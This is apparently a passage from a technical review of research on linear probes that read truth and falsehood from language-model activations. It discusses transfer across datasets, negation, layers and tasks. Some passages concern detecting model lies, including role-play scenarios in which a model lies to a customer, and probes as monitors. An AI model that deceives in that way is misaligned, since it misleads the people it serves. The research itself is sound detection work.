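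U = (R − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 if the probe does no better than the simple description and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Suppose a probe has 80% accuracy on the binary version of TruthfulQA and the ceiling is 100%. U would be 0.60 (0.30/0.50) with guessing as the floor, but 0.36 (0.111/0.311) with the six-feature classifier's 68.9% as the floor.

U is only approximate for published probes on language models, because Garg can't estimate the ceiling and sets it to 1. This lowers a positive U if the true ceiling is below 1. The floors are also estimates, and a better wording-only classifier could raise them, which would lower U if the ceiling stayed at 1.

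Garg applied this to the statement datasets of Marks and Tegmark. The floor comes from classifiers that use only the words, word pairs and short character strings in a statement. On most of the datasets, these classifiers are near chance. They get 46% on statements about which country a city is in, 45% on the negated versions and 53% on statements about companies. The highest floor outside the number comparisons is 65%, on translations of Spanish words, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 52% to 76%.

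The floor for cities is low partly because the dataset was carefully designed. Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong country for each false statement at random, weighted by how often each country appears in the true statements. A statement ending in "China" is therefore about as likely to be false as true. This control isn't possible for TruthfulQA's misconceptions, because the false answer has to be something people believe.

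The exceptions are two datasets of number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The wording-only classifiers get 99% on the "larger than" statements and 97% on the "smaller than" ones, presumably because a phrase such as "than fifty" shows that the second number is small, which makes a "larger than" statement more likely to be true. With enough labelled examples, a classifier can learn a weight for each number word and in effect compare the numbers. A probe's 99% score when trained and tested on one of these datasets is therefore very weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

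#### Wording on transfer

Testing on a different dataset is more informative. Garg trains the wording-only classifier on the same source dataset as the probe, then applies both to the target dataset without retraining. The table compares the results with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark report for mean-difference probes on two sizes of Meta's Llama-2 model. Chance accuracy is about 0.50 throughout.

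| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The two transfers to Spanish translations support the probes. Probes trained on number comparisons judge translations correctly 97% of the time (U = 0.94), even though the wording of number comparisons is useless for this task. For negated translations, U is 0.92 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one. The probes can't have learned what they use here from the words and phrases in their training statements.

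A classifier that only counts words wouldn't reveal whether a probe tracks likelihood instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 between the truth of the Spanish translations and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to them, so a probe that tracked likelihood could do well there. The negated translations are a stronger test, because the correlation there is −0.89 and a probe that tracked likelihood would get most of them wrong.

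The other two transfers support the probes much less. A wording-only classifier trained on "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the phrases that indicated truth in training now indicate falsehood. The 13B model's probe is almost as bad, at 7%. The 70B model's probe gets 55%, which is far above the wording-only classifier but barely better than guessing. On negated cities, the 13B probe does better, at 75%, while the 70B probe gets only 37%, close to the wording-only classifier's 35%.

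The wording-only classifier's two reversals have different causes. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements share general cues that point to opposite answers, so the classifier gets every statement wrong. The cities dataset has almost no general cues, and the classifier scores 35% on negated cities because it memorised the original statements. Each negated statement repeats a city and country from the original dataset with "not" added and the label reversed, so the classifier gets the pairs it memorised wrong. A linear classifier, which memorised less, scores 47%. The 70B probe's similar score of 37% is therefore only weak evidence that it relies on wording. The probe could instead be tracking how closely the city and country are associated, as in the earlier example of Paris and France.

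Garg does not compute U for these two transfers because a floor well below chance makes it misleading. For the 70B probe on "smaller than", the formula would give (0.55 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.55. This would make the probe seem more than halfway to a perfect score, even though it scored barely above chance.

### Labels that cancel out answer length

A floor shows how much wording could contribute, but it doesn't stop a probe from using wording. Correct and wrong answers may differ in length or phrasing, and a probe trained to separate them directly could learn these differences. Bhandari and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing what the probe has to predict. They trained probes on answers that their three small models, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, gave to 20,000 TriviaQA questions.

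They begin by appending the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe then has to predict whether the appended word agrees with the answer's actual correctness. This gives four classes:

| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | agrees (1) |
| Correct | "False" | disagrees (0) |
| Wrong | "True" | disagrees (0) |
| Wrong | "False" | agrees (1) |

Finally, they balance the training data so that all four classes are the same size. Suppose there are 100 correct answers that average 3 words and 100 wrong answers that average 8 words. With ordinary correct-or-wrong labels, length is a strong cue. With the new labels, the "agrees" group contains the 100 correct answers followed by "True" and the 100 wrong answers followed by "False", so its answers average 5.5 words. The "disagrees" group contains the same 200 answers with the other word appended, so its answers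 also average 5.5 words. The probe therefore can't use an answer's length to predict the label. Nor can it use the answer's style, its negations, the question it responds to, or the appended word on its own.

The probe therefore has to combine the appended word with something about the answer. Bhandari and colleagues trained their main probes, which were small neural networks, only on TriviaQA and tested them on questions from HaluEval and PopQA. The length difference in HaluEval's answers doesn't affect this test, because the models wrote their own answers to its questions. AUROC was 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA. These scores are clearly better than chance, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.57 would be of little use for catching errors.

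For comparison, they trained the same kind of network with binary labels. Each cell below gives the four-class probe's AUROC, then the binary probe's.

| Model | TriviaQA (training dataset) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.759 / 0.769 | 0.745 / 0.654 | 0.653 / 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.687 / 0.752 | 0.710 / 0.694 | 0.678 / 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.732 / 0.615 | 0.678 / 0.607 | 0.573 / 0.585 |

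The four-class probes did better than the binary probes in five of the six tests on new datasets. For Gemma and Llama, the binary probes did better on TriviaQA but worse elsewhere, as we would expect if they had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. Qwen fits this explanation less well because its binary probe was already much worse on TriviaQA.

The two methods differ in where they take activations as well as in their labels. The four-class probe uses activations at the appended "True" or "False", while the binary probe uses those at the end of the answer. Appending the word "True" may lead the model to compute something about the answer's correctness that it otherwise wouldn't, and this could help the probe whatever labels it was trained on. Bhandari and colleagues point out that training binary probes at the appended word would separate the two effects, but they haven't done this.

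The test sets also differ. Each answer should produce two examples for the four-class probe and one for the binary probe, but the sizes don't match this ratio in three of the six comparisons. For Llama on PopQA, for example, the four-class set has 1,420 examples, or 710 answers, while the binary set has 2,883. The mismatched comparisons include both of Gemma's, where the four-class probe had its largest leads. In the three comparisons where the sizes match to within one answer, the four-class probe was ahead by 0.016 and 0.071 and behind by 0.012, so the case for the new labels is much weaker than a lead in five of six comparisons suggests.

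Balancing also leaves neural networks a way to use length. In the example above, the network could learn to predict agreement when a short answer precedes "True" or a long answer precedes "False". This is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, in which the two features are informative only in combination, and it would work exactly as well as length did with binary labels. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be using such a rule. A linear probe is better protected because it can't combine two separate features this way. The strongest linear probes on TriviaQA also transferred, with AUROCs of 0.63–0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56–0.66 on PopQA, but they did worse than the neural networks in five of the six tests.

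The networks' advantage could come from truth rather than from shortcuts such as length, because the four-class labels cancel out both. Each label group contains equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so correctness alone doesn't predict the label. If the activations had one coordinate for correctness and another for the appended word, a network could predict agreement by combining them, which a linear probe can't do. A linear probe only succeeds if the model has already computed whether the word and the answer agree. The networks could be combining the appended word with correctness, with length or with both, and their AUROC doesn't distinguish between these.

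For the same reason, a mean-difference direction from the four-class labels is not a truth direction in the usual sense. In the two-coordinate example, the truth coordinate t and the hedging coordinate h would both cancel out, leaving only whatever represents agreement with the appended word. When Bhandari and colleagues applied their neural-network probes at the end of the answer, with no word appended, the AUROC was 0.70 for Gemma but not significantly above chance for Llama or Qwen. Steering a model along the mean-difference direction might make it more likely to treat a "True" or "False" label as correct without making its own answers more truthful.

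## How probes trained on true and false statements transfer

Probes are easier to test on plain statements than on answers, because nobody has to grade a refusal or a long, qualified reply. The model processes a sentence such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and the probe uses the model's activations to classify it as true or false. In most of the standard statement datasets, it is also hard to tell true statements from false ones by wording alone. So a probe that does well on statements unlike its training data has probably picked up something about the facts.

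### New topics and negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a dataset that much of this research still draws on. It has 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they turned entries in tables of properties into true statements and made false ones by using a value from another row, so hydrogen's atomic number becomes 34. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then removed 48 statements that either of two human checkers questioned.

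The probe was a small neural network, trained on activations from five topics and tested on the sixth so that it couldn't rely on facts or vocabulary specific to the test topic. On OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, it averaged 71% accuracy at the best of five layers, with 81% on cities and on companies but only 61% on animals. On Llama-2-7B it averaged 83%. The same kind of network trained on BERT, an older text encoder, averaged 54%. Prompting OPT itself with a few labelled examples did no better than that. OPT's activations therefore carried information about truth that was hard to get from BERT or from OPT's own answers.

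Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B, a larger model with 60 layers, and added a seventh dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals. They tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which had hardly appeared in the training data. About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing gives roughly 50% accuracy.

| Training statements | Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
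|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other affirmative topics | Facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Other affirmative topics | Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| All affirmative topics and negated companies | Negated facts | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Other affirmative topics | Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Other affirmative topics | Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| All affirmative topics and negated facts | Negated companies | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

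Five of the six results for probes trained without negated examples are below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in even slightly different ones. That seems right for these particular probes.

The experiments with negated training examples are weaker evidence that better training can't help. For the test on negated facts, only about 3% of the training data was negated (550 statements, against more than 16,000 affirmative ones). The training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, with the opposite labels. This could have hurt the probe as easily as helped it, though Levinstein and Herrmann treat it as an advantage. A probe that had memorised those statements would tend to get their negations wrong, as the wording-only classifier did with negated cities.

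### Cleaner statements and larger models

Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and varied both the training data and model size. They trained probes on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2, using the activations at the full stop that ends each statement. They chose the layer by swapping activations between a true and a false statement and finding where this changed whether the model labelled the statement true or false.

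Transfer generally improved with model size. On the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons transferred well to Spanish translations with all three probing methods, not just the mean difference. Training on both affirmative and negated city statements, rather than affirmative ones alone, also raised average accuracy on other datasets, mostly through gains on negated translations.

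Training on opposites improves transfer, probably because they cancel misleading features, as mixing datasets A and C did in the two-coordinate example. The probe doesn't need to see the word "not", since adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also improved transfer and neither dataset contains any negation.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their truth probes could be detecting how likely a text is. They trained other probes on passages with no factual claim, which ended in either the token that a smaller LLaMA model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where true statements are also likely ones, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. The truth probes must therefore use something more than likelihood.

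The mean-difference probe generalised poorly even in the 70B model, despite being trained on both affirmative and negated city statements, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

### A direction that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a simple account of the failure on negations. They model the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

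Here μ is the average activation for that kind of statement, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a second vector, which they call the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Affirmative statements lie further along t_P when they are true, and negated statements when they are false.

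The product τ·p is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have τ·p = +1, because Paris is in France. So t_P can be any feature that tracks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of negation. This fits the close association that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

The mean-difference directions for the two kinds of statement are then:

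affirmative: 2(t_G + t_P)
negated: 2(t_G − t_P)

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the first of these, which mixes the two directions. Up to a positive factor, its gap between true and false negated statements is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between the two directions. If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative, so false negations score higher on average than true ones. If they are equally long, true and false negations get the same average score. If t_G is longer, the probe works on negations, though usually less well than on affirmative statements. Training on an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because the average of the two mean differences is 2t_G.

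Bürger and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 12, with six topics in affirmative and negated form. The direction learned from affirmative statements barely separated true negated statements from false ones, which is what the formula gives when t_G and t_P are about the same length. Used alone as a probe, t_P classified most affirmative statements correctly and nearly all negated ones incorrectly.

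They then built a classifier from t_G. A second input indicates whether the statement is negated, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. The classifier also corrects for length, because the truth signal weakens in longer statements. It averaged 93.9% accuracy on topics left out of training, while ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements, averaged 94.5%. So the balanced training data mattered for new topics, and the special classifier did not improve accuracy.

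The classifier did do better than logistic regression on less familiar material. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data, it averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression. In role-playing scenarios where the model had clearly lied or clearly told the truth, for example as an estate agent asked about termites, it got 95%, compared with 79%. The role-playing test has only 104 replies, and one of the researchers labelled them all by hand.

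When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the training activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer generalised. The model apparently has other features that correlate with truth only within one topic. A probe trained on a single topic can rely on these features, which is another reason to train on several topics.

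### Layers at which the two directions trade places

Poulis and colleagues repeated this analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on simple statements about cities is almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on the negated versions its AUROC is close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always scores false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data works well on both kinds of statement.

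They also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 0.38 of this variance and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounts for about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G accounts for more than t_P, whose share is shrinking.

These shares roughly match the formula. If the two directions are at right angles, their shares of the variance are proportional to their squared lengths, so the gap on negations is proportional to 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28 at layer 7 and to 0 at layer 12. On affirmative statements, the gap is proportional to the sum of the shares, which is 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12. The match can only be approximate because Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, but the formula correctly predicts the reversal in the early layers. The equal shares at layer 12 also explain why Bürger and colleagues,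 who looked only at that layer, found two directions of similar importance. Poulis and colleagues call this layer a transitional stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in plots of Llama-2-13B's activations, where true and false statements about cities and their negated versions separate in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

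Poulis and colleagues' suggestion that the early probes capture surface features, mainly sentence polarity, is misleading, because the layer 4 probe has an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements. A probe that only detected whether a sentence contains "not" would give all of these statements about the same score, so its AUROC on them would be near 0.5. The activations at layer 4 must therefore already carry information about which city is in which country, but the early layers do not yet reflect the effect of negation on that information.

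### Differences between models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure on negations comes more from the language model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and five for Llama-3.1-70B. They generalised on all six only for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For most of these models, the choice of probe made little difference.

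The trend is suggestive, but the test is lenient because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe at 0.55 counts the same as one at 0.99. They also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For the 8B models this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A somewhat later layer might have given success on all six topics.

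Some of the difference between models seems real. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers, and Bao and colleagues probed them at nearly the same depth, yet Llama-2-7B failed on every topic. A test at every layer would be needed to tell whether Llama-2-7B never develops a direction that takes negation into account or develops one only at a later layer.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports the reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, a direction fitted to affirmative statements has an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction has an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements, so even this small model represents truth in a way that works for negations, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements doesn't capture it.

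Vicidomini also studies how the geometry depends on a model's factual knowledge. For 14 small models, he measured the share of 200 factual prompts that each completed correctly, then compared two probes that classify statements as true or false from its activations. One uses only the main direction of difference between true and false versions of the same sentence, and the other is a logistic regression on the full activations. He claims that within a model family, the gap between the probes' AUROCs shrinks as the share of correct completions rises, and takes this to mean that truth occupies more dimensions when a model lacks the factual knowledge.

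The gap does not consistently shrink as models become more knowledgeable. In the Qwen family, it falls from 0.057 for the least knowledgeable model to 0.039 for the most knowledgeable, but reaches 0.062 for a model in between. Granite's gap rises slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b completed fewer facts than the base version but had a much smaller gap, at 0.007 compared with 0.098.

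Logistic regression also reads activations along a single direction, so its better performance isn't evidence of extra dimensions. It may have found a better direction, for example by avoiding features that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

Comparisons within model families in the same data are simpler and more convincing. As the share of known facts rises from 28% to 40% across the five Qwen models, the logistic regression's AUROC rises at every step, from 0.762 to 0.883. The larger Llama and Granite models also have higher shares of known facts and higher AUROCs than the smaller models in their families. We would expect this if a model's activations can separate true from false only for facts it has learned.

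### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Many statements can't be checked by recalling a fact, and the probes do much worse on them. Poulis and colleagues used the same cities and countries but wrote statements that take more steps to check. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is still easy for the probes, probably because the model only has to check that both are in France. With five cities, even a probe trained on that task has an AUROC of only 0.82. Most of the drop comes between two cities and three, and the AUROC changes little after that.

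A probe trained on the two-city version scores only 0.57 on the five-city version. So the activations for the longer lists contain some information about truth, but not along the direction that works for the shorter ones.

Arithmetic shows a similar decline. In equations with one operation, truth becomes readable later in the network than for facts about cities, but by layer 25 a probe separates correct equations from incorrect ones well. This probe transfers to the simple factual statements, including negations and conjunctions, with an average AUROC of 0.96, even though equations have little in common with sentences about cities. But it loses much of its accuracy on equations with two operations and more on those with three. Even a probe trained on two operations has an AUROC below 0.65 on three.

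It is unclear how much these failures have to do with truth. The incorrect equations are off by at most 10, and a small model may not have computed the right result by the final full stop. If so, its activations don't represent whether the equation is correct, and a probe cannot detect it. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers would help settle this, but Poulis and colleagues did not do so. Longer tasks also have longer statements, so difficulty and length vary together.

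The prompt can affect transfer as much as the task does. In one condition, Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting truth direction was almost at right angles to the one from the bare statement. Probes trained on bare statements lost a lot of accuracy at some layers when tested on statements with instructions. But instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. The average AUROC rose to 1.0 for probes trained on one operation and to 0.96 for probes trained on two, which had transferred poorly without instructions.

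In the control prompts, replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer" gave directions very close to those for bare statements. Putting a nonsense sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it changed the direction somewhat but didn't improve transfer. The effect therefore seems to need both a request for a judgement and a point where the model is about to give one.

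When the prompt asks whether a statement is true, the probe may just detect the word the model is about to write. This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts that ask for "True" or "False" and prompts that ask for "Yes" or "No" gave very similar directions. But the probe could still be detecting the model's upcoming answer in some more general form. That would be useful for monitoring, but it differs from detecting a representation of truth that the model forms whenever it processes a statement.

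These results come from small models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the details vary between them. In the Gemma models, for instance, instructions mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts, not from arithmetic.

### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on simple statements work on questions and answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B and two datasets: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, for which the model wrote 20 answers to each question. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements did better than chance on both datasets. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, which suggests that training on clean, simple statements can work better than training on data that closely matches the test.

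In a practical test, the best probe filtered the model's TriviaQA answers, accepting 80.3% of them. The share of correct answers rose from 55.3% before filtering to 64.1% after. By these figures, the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

### Training data, layer or model

The reversal on negations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on both the layer and the training data. Using the middle layers instead of layer 7 removes it, even with the same training data. At layer 12, adding negated statements to the training data makes a probe work on both affirmative and negated statements, as Bürger and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. So a reversal at one layer, in a probe trained only on affirmative statements, is very weak evidence about whether the model represents truth.

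The early failure in LLaMA-30B is different because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers. If LLaMA-30B develops like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, any reversal should have ended before those layers. The training data had very few negations, which could plausibly explain the failure, but so could the model, which is older than the ones that generalise well. Nobody has yet run a balanced training set through every layer of LLaMA-30B to decide between these explanations.

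When a probe does badly even on the kind of statement it was trained on, as happens with long lists and three-step equations, the model is the more likely cause. More training examples from other tasks won't help if the activations at the final token don't separate true from false. The cause is less clear when a probe fails to transfer from two cities to five. A direction exists for five-city lists, and training on both lengths might find one that works for both, but Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on a single task and so didn't test this.

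AUROC compares true and false statements within one dataset, so it can also miss a failure across datasets. A probe can have an AUROC of 1.0 on each of two datasets even if it gives every statement in the first a higher score than every statement in the second. No single cut-off would then separate true from false statements in both. Bürger and colleagues avoid this problem in some of their tests by subtracting each dataset's average, which isn't possible for a single new statement of unknown type.

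### What a shared labelling rule leaves open

These datasets all use essentially the same labelling rule, which counts a plain assertion as true if it agrees with a reference source or a calculation. The studies also share much of their material. Bürger and colleagues took most of their affirmative statements from the two earlier datasets, Bao and colleagues reused that collection, and Poulis and colleagues used the statements about cities. The studies' agreement is good evidence that the results hold across models, but weaker evidence that they hold across different notions of truth.

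Success on these datasets doesn't show whether a probe tracks truth or common belief. If popular opinion is wrong about 5 of 1,000 statements, a probe that tracks popular opinion perfectly will still score 99.5%. Negating the statements doesn't separate the two, because it reverses both. "Paris is not in France" is false, and nearly everyone thinks it is false. Tests on negated statements can therefore rule out association and likelihood as the whole explanation, but not common belief. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

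The probes also did better than chance when tested on some answers that depend on a supplied text. But the science and reference passages in these tests aren't designed to contradict what the model knows, so an answer that is faithful to the passage will usually also be true. In the summarisation test, the true summaries came from the original dataset and the false ones from a separate collection of hallucinated summaries, so a probe could have detected a difference in style.

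The statement datasets also contain nothing like "I have no comment", so a probe that perfectly separates true from false statements could still give such an answer any score. Accuracy on statements therefore can't predict whether steering along the probe's direction makes a model more or less willing to answer.

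## One truth direction or many: transfer across tasks and kinds of truth

Probes trained on varied factual statements usually work on other factual statements. Researchers disagree about whether they still work when the task changes, for example from trivia to mathematics, or when "true" means true within a novel or morally right. Some think a model has a separate truth direction for each task, while others think it has a general one that a probe will learn if its training data are varied enough.

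### Error detectors that work on one kind of task

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four models and ten datasets to detect errors in the models' own answers. On new datasets, the probes rarely did better than a baseline that uses only the probability the model assigned to its answer. They concluded that truthfulness is "skill-specific", so a probe may carry over to tasks that need similar skills but not to others.

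Their scoring overstates transfer. They report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets a perfect score. The mean-difference probe in the two-coordinate example, which has an AUROC of 0.03 on dataset C, would get 0.97. In practice, nobody could tell that a probe was reversed, and so correct for it, without labels from the new dataset.

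Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had three small models answer questions from seven datasets. Another language model graded each answer against a reference. The probes used activations at or just before the token that ends the answer. They transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but mostly failed to transfer between these sets and biology questions (BioASQ) or mathematical word problems (SVAMP and the harder GSM8K).

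*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found much the same with classifiers that use a small set of individual neurons. Across five models and six domains, the classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 within the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. Those trained to spot vulnerable code reached only 0.585 even within their own domain, so they could not be expected to transfer well.

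Some of these failures may have little to do with truth. Several of the tasks, such as judging whether a piece of code is vulnerable, allow only a few answers. If a model calls too much code vulnerable, that answer will be wrong more often than the alternative. A probe can then predict errors by detecting which answer the model gave, but this can't help on a different task.

Failures to transfer matter in practice, whatever their cause. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of seven datasets and used them to accept or reject answers from the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious way of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

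### What the separate probes have in common

The usual way to compare two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Azizian and colleagues found a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of probes. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7, and each also transferred well to the other's dataset. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

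They treat low similarity as the cause of the failures, but a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer. "Orthogonal" is also too strong for many cosines below 0.5. The model in their main experiments has 3,584 activations per token, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 would be low for two versions of the same direction, but much higher than expected for unrelated directions.

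They also compared tasks using sparse probes. They added a penalty to logistic regression, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only the remaining coordinates. Sparse probes were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but for most pairs of tasks fewer than 15% of the coordinates overlapped. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the overlap was above 30%.

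Sparse probes can differ even when they track the same thing, so this may not be evidence of separate mechanisms. If several coordinates carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small chance differences can determine which one it keeps. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their sparse classifiers on the same task with different random seeds, two versions shared on average only 47% of their selected neurons. Their classifiers choose from hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even probes tracking the same direction should be expected to overlap by well under 100%.

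Azizian and colleagues then tested whether they could rebuild the direction for one task from the other six. If θ₁ to θ₆ are the weights of the other probes, they looked for the best direction of the form

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆,

using labelled answers from the target task to choose the six α values. The rebuilt probe did worse than one trained freely on the target task. So the target's best direction includes something that the other six lack.

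The tasks could still share a truth direction. Suppose that each task's direction is g + sᵢ, where g is the shared truth direction, sᵢ is specific to the task, and all of these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Any two probes then have a cosine of 0.5. The best combination of six probes is their sum, 6g + s₁ + … + s₆, which has a cosine of 6/√42 = 0.93 with g. Its cosine with the seventh task's direction is only 0.65, because no combination of the six includes s₇. The rebuilding test would fail here even though the combination closely matches the shared direction.

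The acceptance rates suggest that some of what the probes learn carries over to new datasets. With the default threshold, probes trained on six datasets accepted 52% of the correct answers on the seventh and 34% of the wrong ones, which is poor but better than chance.

Some of the failure on biology may come from the subject matter. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) removes the part of an answer's activations that lies along the question's activations, then trains a detector on what remains. After training on TriviaQA, SQuAD (a reading-comprehension dataset) and Natural Questions, this detector had the best AUROC on biology questions in all four models tested. It also lost the least AUROC compared with training on biology directly. An ordinary probe's truth direction may therefore include information about the topic.

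### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that probes fail to transfer because their training data are too narrow. They first trained probes only on TruthfulQA, using the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Logistic regression probes were 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gets 50%. Mean-difference probes fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on the same eight datasets. These results cast doubt on interventions that take their direction from TruthfulQA alone, as the one by Li and colleagues did.

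For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets and grouped them into 17 tasks, including question answering, sentiment analysis and summarisation. They trained on 14 tasks and tested on the other three: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. The table compares this with training that also included examples from the test datasets. The model is Llama-2-7B-chat.

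| Probe and test data | Test tasks left out of training | Test datasets included in training |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all eight datasets | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Mean difference, all eight datasets | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Logistic regression, XSum summaries | 64.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean difference, XSum summaries | 75.8% | 78.1% |

With the test tasks left out of training, both probes did better than asking the model, which got 64.8%. More training tasks generally improved the results. The number of examples mattered much less, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. The lead over asking the model varies a lot between models. For the mean difference, it is 18 points on Mistral-7B but only about one point on Llama-2-13B-chat.

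The hold-out is less strict than it seems. The training tasks appear to include long-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the short-answer versions are among the test datasets. GPT-4 made the long answers by rewriting the short ones, including the wrong ones. It also wrote the wrong answers and summaries for several training and test datasets, so a probe could learn patterns in GPT-4's writing instead of truth.

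Neither problem explains the overall result. In four of the test datasets, the wrong answers come from existing multiple-choice options, and no rewritten version appears in the training data. On these four, logistic regression averages 68.5% and the mean difference 71.5%, about the same as on all eight. But in three of the four, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence or story. The direction could partly track how well an answer fits its context, which differs from truth but is useful for all of these tasks.

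Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a larger benefit from mixed training. They gave 11 models correct and incorrect answers. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, but those trained on several datasets together reached 0.73 to 0.91 on a dataset left out of training. This range covers only instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. It also excludes HaluEval, where transfer stayed below chance, possibly in part because its hallucinated and correct answers differ in length.

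### Five kinds of truth

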